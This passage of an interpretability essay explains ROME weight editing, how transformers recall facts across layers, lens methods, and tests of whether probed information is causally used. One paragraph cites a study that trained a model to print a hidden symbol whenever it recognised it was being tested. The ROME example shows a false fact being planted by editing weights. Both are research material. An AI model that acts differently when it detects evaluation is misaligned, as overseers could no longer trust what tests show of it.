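- "Eiffel Tower" has the key (0.8, −0.6), and its value "Paris" is (1, −1).

The matrix that returns both values is

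$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both facts depend on all four numbers, so no single entry contains either of them. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the subject's key, $v_*$ is the new value, and $C$ summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. In the example, $C$ is the identity matrix and the second row of $W$ becomes (−1.4, −0.2). Both keys then return "Paris", so the edit has changed one fact and left the other alone. In a real model, ROME finds $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. On one standard test it succeeded for 99.8% of facts.

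Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that this success is weak evidence of where the original fact was. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. ROME scored at least 96% on average at every layer they tried except the last. An edit can therefore override a fact at a layer where causal tracing gives little evidence of it.

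ROME edits a particular layer, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple form of that change to identify the layer from the weights. This applies to facts that researchers insert, but facts learned in training need not have a similar form.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J as three steps. For "Beats Music is owned by", the steps are:

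1. Early MLPs enrich the state at the last token of "Beats Music" with many related properties.
2. The last position in the prompt receives information about the relation, "is owned by".
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract "Apple" from the enriched state.

Each step has some causal support. Removing the outputs of early MLP layers in GPT-2 lowered the share of related words among the top tokens the lens decodes from the subject's hidden state by about 88%. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

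The third step involves more than copying. At extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens the lens read from the subject's state, but first in the attention output. In 30% of such cases in GPT-2, the weights of some attention head also linked the subject to the answer. So part of the fact can be in attention weights rather than in the MLPs, where the key-value account places it.

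### Facts spread over many layers

Recall looks even less like fetching one item when a model has to list several cities in a country. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) finds that the model first raises the scores of all the answers and then suppresses those it has already given. Several components therefore determine the next city by adding to and subtracting from these scores.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process a subject before the model can state a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the state of "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". They then searched for a minimal set of layers up to that point, feeding the output of one chosen layer directly into the next.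 The skipped layers received states from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates. They repeated this for 2,000 facts in each of two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the subject's state is ready | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Facts whose minimal set skips at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different set that also works | 80% | 83% |
| Average last layer of the alternative set | 13.9 | 18.1 |

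Most facts needed several layers, which is good evidence against storage in a single place. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where the sets of layers skipped less than one layer on average. Hochman and colleagues also concede that the model might not use the alternative sets when it runs normally, since the researchers found those sets only by intervening.

Even once the subject was ready, its hidden state often did not contain everything the model used. When all the later layers received this state but the subject's earlier states were replaced, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. Later positions had also been using those earlier states through attention.

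They found little sign that the model identifies a name first and then looks up its properties. Using a method like Kaplan and colleagues', they recovered the subject's full name from a state along the minimal path for only 13% of names in Llama and 9% in Qwen. The method may have missed some names, but the model seems able to recall a subject's properties even when this method can't recover the name from those states.

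Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the editing puzzle. If a subject's state has to pass through several steps, changing any of them can change the answer, even if that step did not supply the fact. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing.

### What "stored in the weights" can mean

A model can't build everything from general rules. The tokens "ta" and "ble" don't imply a piece of furniture, and the name "Space Needle" doesn't imply Seattle. Since the prompt doesn't supply this information either, the weights have to contain something specific to each word and each fact, and the dispute is about what form it takes.

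A fact is stored in a strong sense if it has its own place in the weights, where a researcher could find it and remove it without affecting anything else. Engram's table comes close to this, although different token sequences can share a row. Most evidence suggests that ordinary transformers don't store facts this way, since recall involves several layers, both attention and MLPs, and often more than one possible route through the network.

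In a weaker sense, a fact is stored if training has set the weights so that the right input leads to the right answer. The two-fact matrix above stores facts in this sense. Multiplying it by one key returns "Seattle" and by the other returns "Paris", so retrieval and computation are the same operation here, and a key halfway between the two would return a blend of both values. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) makes a similar point about real models, describing how one MLP could both combine features already in the state and recall new ones.

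So the weights probably contain what a model needs to build the "table" vector each time the word appears, rather than a copy of the vector. Once built, the vector can be reused. Kaplan and colleagues added such vectors to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary as new tokens, after a short training run that left the model's own weights unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted the next token with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% originally.

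## Whether all layers use the same code

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on words, the first layers of Llama 2 7B could often use a hidden state from layers 5 to 7 as an input vector. This is some evidence that layers share a code, meaning that a given direction in the hidden state represents the same thing at every depth. The storage view requires a shared code because later layers must be able to read stored content in the same form. Under the process view, each layer only has to leave the state in a form that the next layer can use, so a shared code isn't necessary.

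### Why the logit lens degrades in early layers

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $J_l$ set to the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the last layer's directions. For a single text and position, the exact derivative is

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_l}\sum_{j>l}(a_j + m_j)$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the running sum, which carries the state forward unchanged. The second term is the response of the remaining layers to a small change in the state. Few layers remain near the end of the model, so this term is usually small there and the logit lens is a good approximation. The term can be large in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and diverged in earlier layers.

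A large second term doesn't prove that the code has changed, though. Suppose layer 2 of the invented model writes 1.5 units of "cloth" for every unit of "table" in its input. The derivative then turns the "table" direction (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1.5). The second coordinate still means "table", but layer 2 has added "cloth" as a consequence. Averaging over many texts should remove consequences that hold only in some texts, but a consequence that holds in most will stay in $J_l$.

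An early state may also mostly encode information that no single token expresses, such as part of speech or position in a sentence. The logit lens would then produce meaningless output even if all the layers used the same code.

### Jacobian-lens readings by depth

Gurnee and colleagues read Sonnet 4.5 at 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100. In one prompt, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens returned words related to the side task at intermediate depths, such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". "Orange" was the top token across a range of layers, although it appears in neither the instruction nor the sentence. In the final layers, the top token changed to "edly", which completes the word.

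In a second prompt, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next token. This looks like a calculation with its steps in the right order, as the process view predicts. Over many such trials, the target almost never appeared in the readings when the prompt gave no instruction about it, but it appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model had to think about it.

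Several measurements divide the layers at about the same places, near depths 38 and 92:

| Measurement | First third or so | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens gives the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| How strongly the reading favors a few tokens | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How long the top token persists across neighboring positions | About as long as chance predicts | Much longer | Close to chance again |
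| Share of the state's dimensions that the lens directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

Persistence across positions distinguishes the middle band from both ends. A reading tied to the input token or the next token should change at every position, whereas a topic such as citrus fruit can last for a whole sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens directions of different layers and found that the layers form three blocks, a long one in the middle and a shorter one at each end. They note that taking only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the similarities among token directions at one layer with those at another. If every direction turned by the same 90 degrees between two layers, "spider" would still be closer to "ant" than to "cloth", and the score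 would be perfect, but a probe trained on the first layer would fail completely on the second. The middle block therefore shows that relations among concepts are stable, but not that its layers use the same code.

The lens's readings have the same problem. Because the lens uses a separate matrix for each layer, it could read "nine" at two layers even if the model represented "nine" along a different direction in each.

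### Whether the early layers are really blank

The noisy readings in the first third of the layers could mean that these layers contain no verbalizable concepts, or only that the lens can't detect them. Yan and colleagues' work on Qwen3-8B somewhat supports the second explanation, because they traced the lens's failure in early layers to nonlinearity and the shape of the distribution of states there.

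Gurnee and colleagues ran one test that doesn't depend on the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings,

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At every layer they measured where the state fell on the line between the state for pure $B$ and the state for pure $A$.

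In the early layers, the state's position on this line was roughly proportional to the blend, so an input that was 30% country $A$ produced a state roughly 30% of the way along. From about depth 38, the state stayed near one end or the other and switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the states for most individual prompts ended up close to one of the two countries.

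This is good evidence that something changes in the model, and not just in the lens, around that depth. It doesn't show that the early layers are blank, because when the input was an unblended country name, that name began to appear in the lens readings after only a few layers. The experiment also uses a new line at every layer, so it can't show whether the direction from one country to the other stays the same from depth 20 to depth 60.

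There is little independent evidence for the three bands. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-27B, which they had trained to print a certain symbol whenever it recognized a test. They averaged the readings over layers 24 to 58 because these correspond to the middle band in Gurnee and colleagues' work. None of their 22 ways of scoring the readings reliably predicted the symbol. But they didn't compare this band with other depths, and linear probes failed at the same task, so the result provides little evidence for or against the bands.

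### What a neuron writes at different depths

An MLP neuron gives a more direct way to ask whether directions keep their meaning, because it always writes along the same one. In the gated MLPs of most recent models, neuron $i$ adds

$$a_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

to the residual stream. The input $x$ determines the activation $a_i$ through the learned vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ and a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The output vector $v_i$, which is the value in Geva and colleagues' key-value account, is the same for every input. As *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the activation in such a model can be negative, and the neuron then writes the opposite of $v_i$.

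Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied these output vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons, partly because many activate on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in layer 28 activates on two questions with little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". An automatic description based only on the texts that activate it didn't mention the name.

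Shone and Dunlap then tested whether the output vectors mean the same thing at different depths by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. If "John" has one direction throughout the model, the vector that layer 28 writes should still promote "John" when added at layer 15. They report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and describe the neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis".

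This is the best evidence so far for a shared code, because it comes from intervening on the hidden states rather than only reading them. But each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector added at layer 15 could reach the unembedding and make the model output "John" even if no layer in between used it. An unchanged effect on the output is therefore stronger evidence that layers preserve the direction than that they use it in the same way.

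A shared code would also be less useful if each neuron wrote a mix of unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that writes one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative would not count. Neither would the "John" neuron, although one "John" is a piece of software and the other an evangelist. The estimate is therefore compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

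Other researchers reached similar conclusions in the same autumn. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the paper's co-author Nick Cammarata estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. (A pole seems to be the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. The percentage does depend on this definition. For example, the neuron in layer 28 is clean only if the tool and the evangelist count as one meaning, "John".

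In the neuron study, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that recall is spread over several layers. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be distributed across the network while each contribution to it remains interpretable.

### Maps from one layer to the next

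Yom Din and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear map can quite accurately predict the whole state at one layer from the state at another, in models of several sizes. Such a map works as a shortcut, because a single matrix multiplication replaces the layers in between.

A shortcut can be accurate even if the layers use different codes. Suppose a layer swapped the second and third numbers of every state, turning (1, 2, 0) into (1, 0, 2) with an ordinary write of (0, −2, 2). A matrix would predict the new state exactly, but the coordinate that had meant "table" would now mean "cloth". The logit lens would fail, while a lens with the right matrix would work perfectly. An accurate linear map therefore shows that a later state is easy to compute from an earlier one, but it shows that the directions are the same only if it is close to the identity.

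In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) tested the linear approximation in two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each vocabulary token, Quemy averaged the hidden states at each layer over all positions where that token came next. For "dog", these positions include that of "the" in "he walked the dog". The averages form a path from layer to layer, and Quemy compared how well a linear map (with a constant term) and a quadratic map predicted each step.

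After Quemy compressed the states to 16 dimensions, the quadratic map was better at every step in both models, but most of this advantage came from the compression. In a control whose steps were linear by construction at full width, the quadratic map was again better at every step, by 88% of the original margin. At full width, only about 3% of the predictable movement of the averaged states in Pythia-160M was nonlinear. For individual states, the median was 17% and the range was 2% to 25%. Most of the nonlinearity is in a layer's response to a particular context, and averaging over texts removes much of that response.

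So the title is accurate for individual states, but a linear map still summarizes a layer's average effect well. Quemy also found that between 4% and 45% of the movement was rotational, depending on the step. Some of this rotation might be a change of code, as in the exchange of coordinates above, but a rotation of the average states doesn't show that any particular concept has a new direction.

### Tokenwise updates

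Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, divided each layer's effect into two parts:

$$h_{l+1} = T(h_l) + r(h_l), \qquad T(x_i) = A(x_i)\,x_i$$

The tokenwise part $T$ predicts a position's next state from that position's current state alone. The matrix $A(x_i)$ varies with the state, so the map is linear around any one state but nonlinear overall. Yoo fitted the map separately around each state, using the most similar states in the data. The remainder $r$ is the part of the next state that $T$ does not predict.

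In five small transformers and two Mamba models, which have no attention, the full update pointed in almost the same direction as the tokenwise prediction. The remainder pointed in a different direction from the prediction, often by more than 60 degrees. Yoo concludes that most of an update resembles a change of coordinates and that the important computation is concentrated in the remainder. If so, the code would change at every layer.

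The measurements don't establish this. A layer that adds a fixed "table" vector whenever a state contains the right pieces changes no coordinates, but its update is also predictable from the state. A large tokenwise part doesn't mean that attention contributes little, because by the middle layers the state at "ble" already contains information from earlier positions and can help predict what attention will add next. Agreement in direction also didn't guarantee an accurate prediction. In one of Yoo's comparisons, the locally linear predictions missed the next state by 41% of its size overall.

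The evidence that the remainder matters more is also indirect. When Yoo replaced states with their tokenwise predictions, larger errors went with larger changes in the output. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in the four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. However, a larger error disturbs the state more, which would normally change the output more whatever the error contained. Adding random errors of the same size would show how much of the correlation is specific to the remainder.

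### Fixed directions in a changing state

These maps are consistent with the neuron study, because a state can change a lot while every direction keeps its meaning. In the running example, layer 2 turns (1, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 3). The two states are about 60 degrees apart, but the second number means "table" and the third means "cloth" in both.

An MLP can also share a code with other layers even though it is nonlinear. Its nonlinearity is all in the activations $a_i$, which set how much of each output vector the layer adds. These amounts can depend on the state in a complicated way without changing the vectors themselves.

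The shared part may also be small. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 lens directions were active at a time in the middle band, and that together these accounted for less than 10% of the variance of the states. The directions for nameable concepts could therefore be stable while most of the state changed. A measurement on the whole state, such as Quemy's or Yoo's, would mainly reflect the remaining variance.

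To separate a shared code from one that changes gradually, a researcher could adapt the swap of "spider" for "ant", which changed the number of legs from 8 to 6. The researcher could make the swap at depth 60 in four ways:

- with the directions from depth 60, to confirm that the swap works there at all
- with the directions from depth 40, unchanged
- with the directions from depth 40 after a linear map from that depth to depth 60
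- with random directions of the same size

If the unchanged directions from depth 40 worked as well as those from depth 60, the two depths would share a code for these concepts. If they worked only after the linear map, the code would have changed in a predictable way. The linear map should be fitted on texts unrelated to animals, because otherwise it might add information about the number of legs to the direction for "ant".

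The right measure is whether the model answers "6", not whether it outputs "ant", because the unembedding could produce "ant" directly from the added vector. The neuron study suggests that the unchanged directions would work between most pairs of layers. They seem most likely to fail when one of the layers is in the first third of the model, where the lens directions differ most from those in the middle band.

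## Whether information that can be decoded is also used

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, researchers have to change the property and check whether the output changes as predicted. This is difficult in language because nobody knows exactly which intermediate quantities a model should compute, whereas in arithmetic a formula gives those quantities.

### Extracting a digit in another base

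Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, which counts from the right and starts at zero. The correct answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after division by $B$. For $N = 255$ and $B = 16$, the steps are as follows:

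| $D$ | $B^D$ | $N/B^D$ | Rounded down | Remainder after dividing by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

In base 16, 255 has a 15 in each of its first two places and nothing in the third. The model writes these answers as "15", "15" and "00".

A model could follow the formula step by step, storing each result in a hidden state for the next step. Darade and Thorat looked for this in three 10-layer models with different random starting weights. On pairings of $N$ and $B$ that did not occur in training, the models averaged 99.83% accuracy.

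The prompt lists $N$, then $B$, then $D$, so attention can bring information about $N$ and $B$ to the position of $D$. Linear probes recovered the formula's intermediate quantities there almost perfectly. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The last column shows the $R^2$ of a linear regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ themselves, without the model.

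| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ of the probe | $R^2$ without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Position of $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down or not | Position of $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities become available in the order that the formula requires, which makes it tempting to conclude that the model follows the formula.

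Probes also recovered the intermediate quantities well from untrained versions of the same networks, in some cases almost as well as after training, which is a reason for caution. At the position of $D$, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score for $B^D$, but at most 33% of the gap for the quotient $N/B^D$. Linear regression on the raw numbers is a weak baseline because it can't divide or raise to a power, whereas even random layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. The probes' data also contained only ten bases, so $B^D$ took only a few dozen values, which appeared in both the training and test examples. Some of the probes' success could therefore come from memorizing.

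### What the output positions read

Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions, which produce the answer, use the quotient. They first blocked attention from those positions to the position of $D$. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 (counting from zero) lowered average accuracy only to 91%, but blocking it in layer 1 as well lowered accuracy to 35%. So most of what the output positions need from $D$ reaches them before the layers where the quotient is easiest to decode. But the quotient is already quite decodable in the earliest layers, so blocking attention can't show which information the output positions were using.

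Patching can. Darade and Thorat ran the model on one prompt but replaced the keys and values that the output positions read at $D$ with those from a second prompt, in every layer. The second prompt differed in only one of the three numbers. If the first prompt is $N = 255$, $B = 16$, $D = 1$, with the answer "15", the test could look like this:

| Second prompt differs in | Example | Its own answer | Model keeps the first answer | Model gives the second answer |
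|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | $N = 100$ | "06" | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | $B = 10$ | "05" | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | $D = 2$ | "00" | 0% | 99.84% |

(The examples are illustrative, and the percentages are the averages that Darade and Thorat report.) Changing $N$ from 255 to 100 changes the rounded quotient from 15 to 6. If the output positions had been using the quotient at $D$, at least some answers should have changed, but none did. They use the value of $D$ from that position instead.

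The quotient is therefore present in the hidden state, but along this route it fails the last of Yetman's conditions, that the information play a causal role in the behavior. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. The circuits they found used about 20% of the possible connections, counted layer by layer, and answered 93.4% of prompts correctly. In these circuits, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly by separate routes.

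Darade and Thorat suggest that a quotient the model computes but doesn't use could be a by-product of sharing weights across positions, because an MLP that helps to calculate the answer at the output positions may produce related quantities at other positions.

The result covers one attention route in small models trained on one task. Darade and Thorat did not trace the calculation at the output positions, where the models may still compute the quotient, and they don't claim that the models never follow the formula. They counted only complete changes of answer, so the test would miss a small effect of $N$ on the probabilities.

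### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a similar test on strings such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. A model that finds these matches might also track the depth, the number of open brackets. In "([{}])", the depth after each token is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

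Two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer were trained on a task involving nested brackets. In four difficult versions of the task, linear probes explained between 71% and 89% of the variance in nesting depth, but removing the probe's directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention connection from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

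This looks like the digit result, but when Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys in the second layer, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by about 0.8 to 0.9, from nearly 1. So the model does seem to use these directions in computing attention. The results may conflict because the probes read states from the final block, where removing a direction can't affect attention that has already been computed.

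A small effect from an ablation doesn't prove that a model makes little use of the information being removed. In one experiment, a probe recovered the type of the matching bracket from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but removing the direction it found did much less damage than blocking the attention connection. A model that predicts the right closing bracket must have the bracket's type in its final state, because that state determines the prediction. The ablation probably left the type available along other directions.

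The evidence for unused information about distance is weaker still. Sharma and colleagues also probed for how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. In the basic version of the task, the probe could decode little of this information. Its predictions correlated only 0.35 with the true distances, and its $R^2$ was slightly negative.

### Counting objects in images

Information can also affect the output when a probe barely detects it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in simple images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats each as a token. It also has an extra token, CLS, whose final state gives the answer.

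Suppose one image contains shapes A and B, and another contains only A. Huang and Chang replaced the state at A in the second image with the state at A from the first. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Both images contain A, so the state at A must also contain information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes could not accurately recover the count from object tokens in these layers.

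In the last layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers.

| Token | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Weak probe accuracy, patching changes the count | Accuracy above 90%, patching has no effect |
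| CLS | Accuracy above 90%, patching has no effect | Patching changes the count |

Part of this pattern follows from the network's design. Object tokens can affect the answer only through attention from the CLS token, so after the last attention sublayer the information in them cannot affect it, even if it is easy to decode. Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token behaves as it does in the middle layers because attention is still bringing it information from the object tokens, which would override the patch.

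The weak probe results in the middle layers don't show that a model can use information that isn't there, because the probe had to identify the exact count from 1 to 10, whereas the patch needed only to distinguish two particular images. Patching also transfers the whole state, including any information a linear probe misses. In one test, Huang and Chang patched a shape's state from an image with four shapes into an image with only that shape. The answer rose to 2 but never reached 4, so the state seems to contain something like "there are other shapes" rather than an exact count. They used one trained model and 20 pairs of images, and they describe their account of the mechanism as preliminary.

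### Splitting a concept into two parts

In these experiments, the information that mattered was often at a different position or layer from the information that was easiest to decode. It can also occupy a small part of a single vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers obtained a vector for each of many concepts by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" it, recording the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector $v$ into two parts:

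$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{16} c_i u_i + r, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

The $u_i$ are the 16 Jacobian-lens directions that together best reconstruct the vector, and $r$ is the remainder. The lens directions accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they exchanged the concept it had chosen for another one, for example soccer for rugby. They counted a trial as a success if the new concept was among the model's top five next tokens:

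| What they exchanged | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of each concept vector made of lens directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

Even the remainder's 5% seems to depend on the lens directions. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, so that later layers could not write the new concept there, the remainder had no effect.

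The experiment made all the changes equally large. The part along the lens directions has about 6.5% of the variance and so roughly a quarter of the remainder's length, which means that matching the two enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that changes along lens directions have much more effect than equally large changes to the remainder, but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength. The test with fixed coordinates suggests that the remainder contributes little by itself.

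The result concerns verbal report, which gives the Jacobian lens some advantage because it selects directions by their effect on what the model says. On 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the part of that step's probe that lies along the lens directions changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the probe did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed. The rest of the probe therefore had more influence on reasoning than on report, but most of that influence passed through the lens directions.

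Other uses of the information do not depend on those directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It must use information about the language to write Spanish, but evidently in a different form from the one it uses to name the language.

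A second task gave the same result for numbers. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Changing the lens coordinates for numbers in the forties to those in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But when the model was asked how many characters a line had, the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. Whether a researcher concludes that the swap changed the model's character count therefore depends on which of these behaviors they test.

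### States that the model would never produce

Interventions can also mislead, because patching may create a state that no real text produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose all the states that real text produces lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on (0, 0), and a researcher combines the first number of the state (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1). Real text produces both of those states, but the combined state (1, 1) is 1.41 from the center, outside the circle.

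Now suppose that a later neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

and writes "cloth" whenever the result is positive. Inside the circle, $x_1 + x_2$ is never more than 1.41, so the neuron is never active on real text. At (1, 1) its value is 0.5. The patch would make the model say "cloth", and the researcher might conclude that the first number normally causes this prediction. In fact the patch has activated a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use.

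Grant and colleagues found that three common methods all moved states away from their natural distribution: patching along an average difference, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. They point out that this can be harmless. Suppose the altered state is $h + v$, where $v$ is the unnatural part, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so that layer's result is the same. Whether the shift matters also depends on the claim being made, since a shift that leaves the final answer intact could still invalidate a claim about what happens in an intermediate layer.

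Grant and colleagues also tested a remedy for patches in learned subspaces. An extra term in the training loss penalizes patched states that are far from natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced this divergence without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. They call the remedy a first step.

The digit experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than many others, because each replacement key and value came from a real run. But the combination was unnatural. When the two prompts differed in $N$, the output positions received information computed from 100 at one position and from 255 at the others. The result for $D$ is still hard to explain as an accident, because a damaged model would be unlikely to give the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

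### Maps that are too flexible

A different problem arises when researchers train the intervention itself. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm with named variables and look for a map $\phi$ that turns hidden states into coordinates, some of which stand for one variable. They then take that variable's coordinates from another run and convert the result back into a hidden state:

$$\hat{h} = \phi^{-1}\big((I - S)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + S\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

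The matrix $S$ selects the variable's coordinates. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the model's output after the exchange matches the algorithm's. If the outputs also match on new examples, researchers normally take this as evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this evidence cannot show which algorithm a network uses if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that different inputs always give different hidden states, which the injectivity theorem supports for standard language models. Another is that every layer has, for each possible output, a state that produces it. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer,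 and return a state that makes the network give that answer, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, interventions on this variable gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

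A linear $\phi$ is much more restricted. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the maps were measuring something in the model. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps also assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map may be. They recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features.

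Testing on new examples can expose some of these false successes. The nonlinear maps failed when the test prompts contained names that were not in the training data. Schiffman's direction for grammatical number, which also affected verbs other than "be", did better on a similar test.

### What a sound inference needs

The claim that a model uses the word "table" at the position of "ble" to predict "cloth" is too vague to test unless it also specifies the layer, the component that reads the information, and the output that depends on it. In the digit models, a single hidden state contained both the value of $D$, which the output positions used, and a quotient that they did not use.

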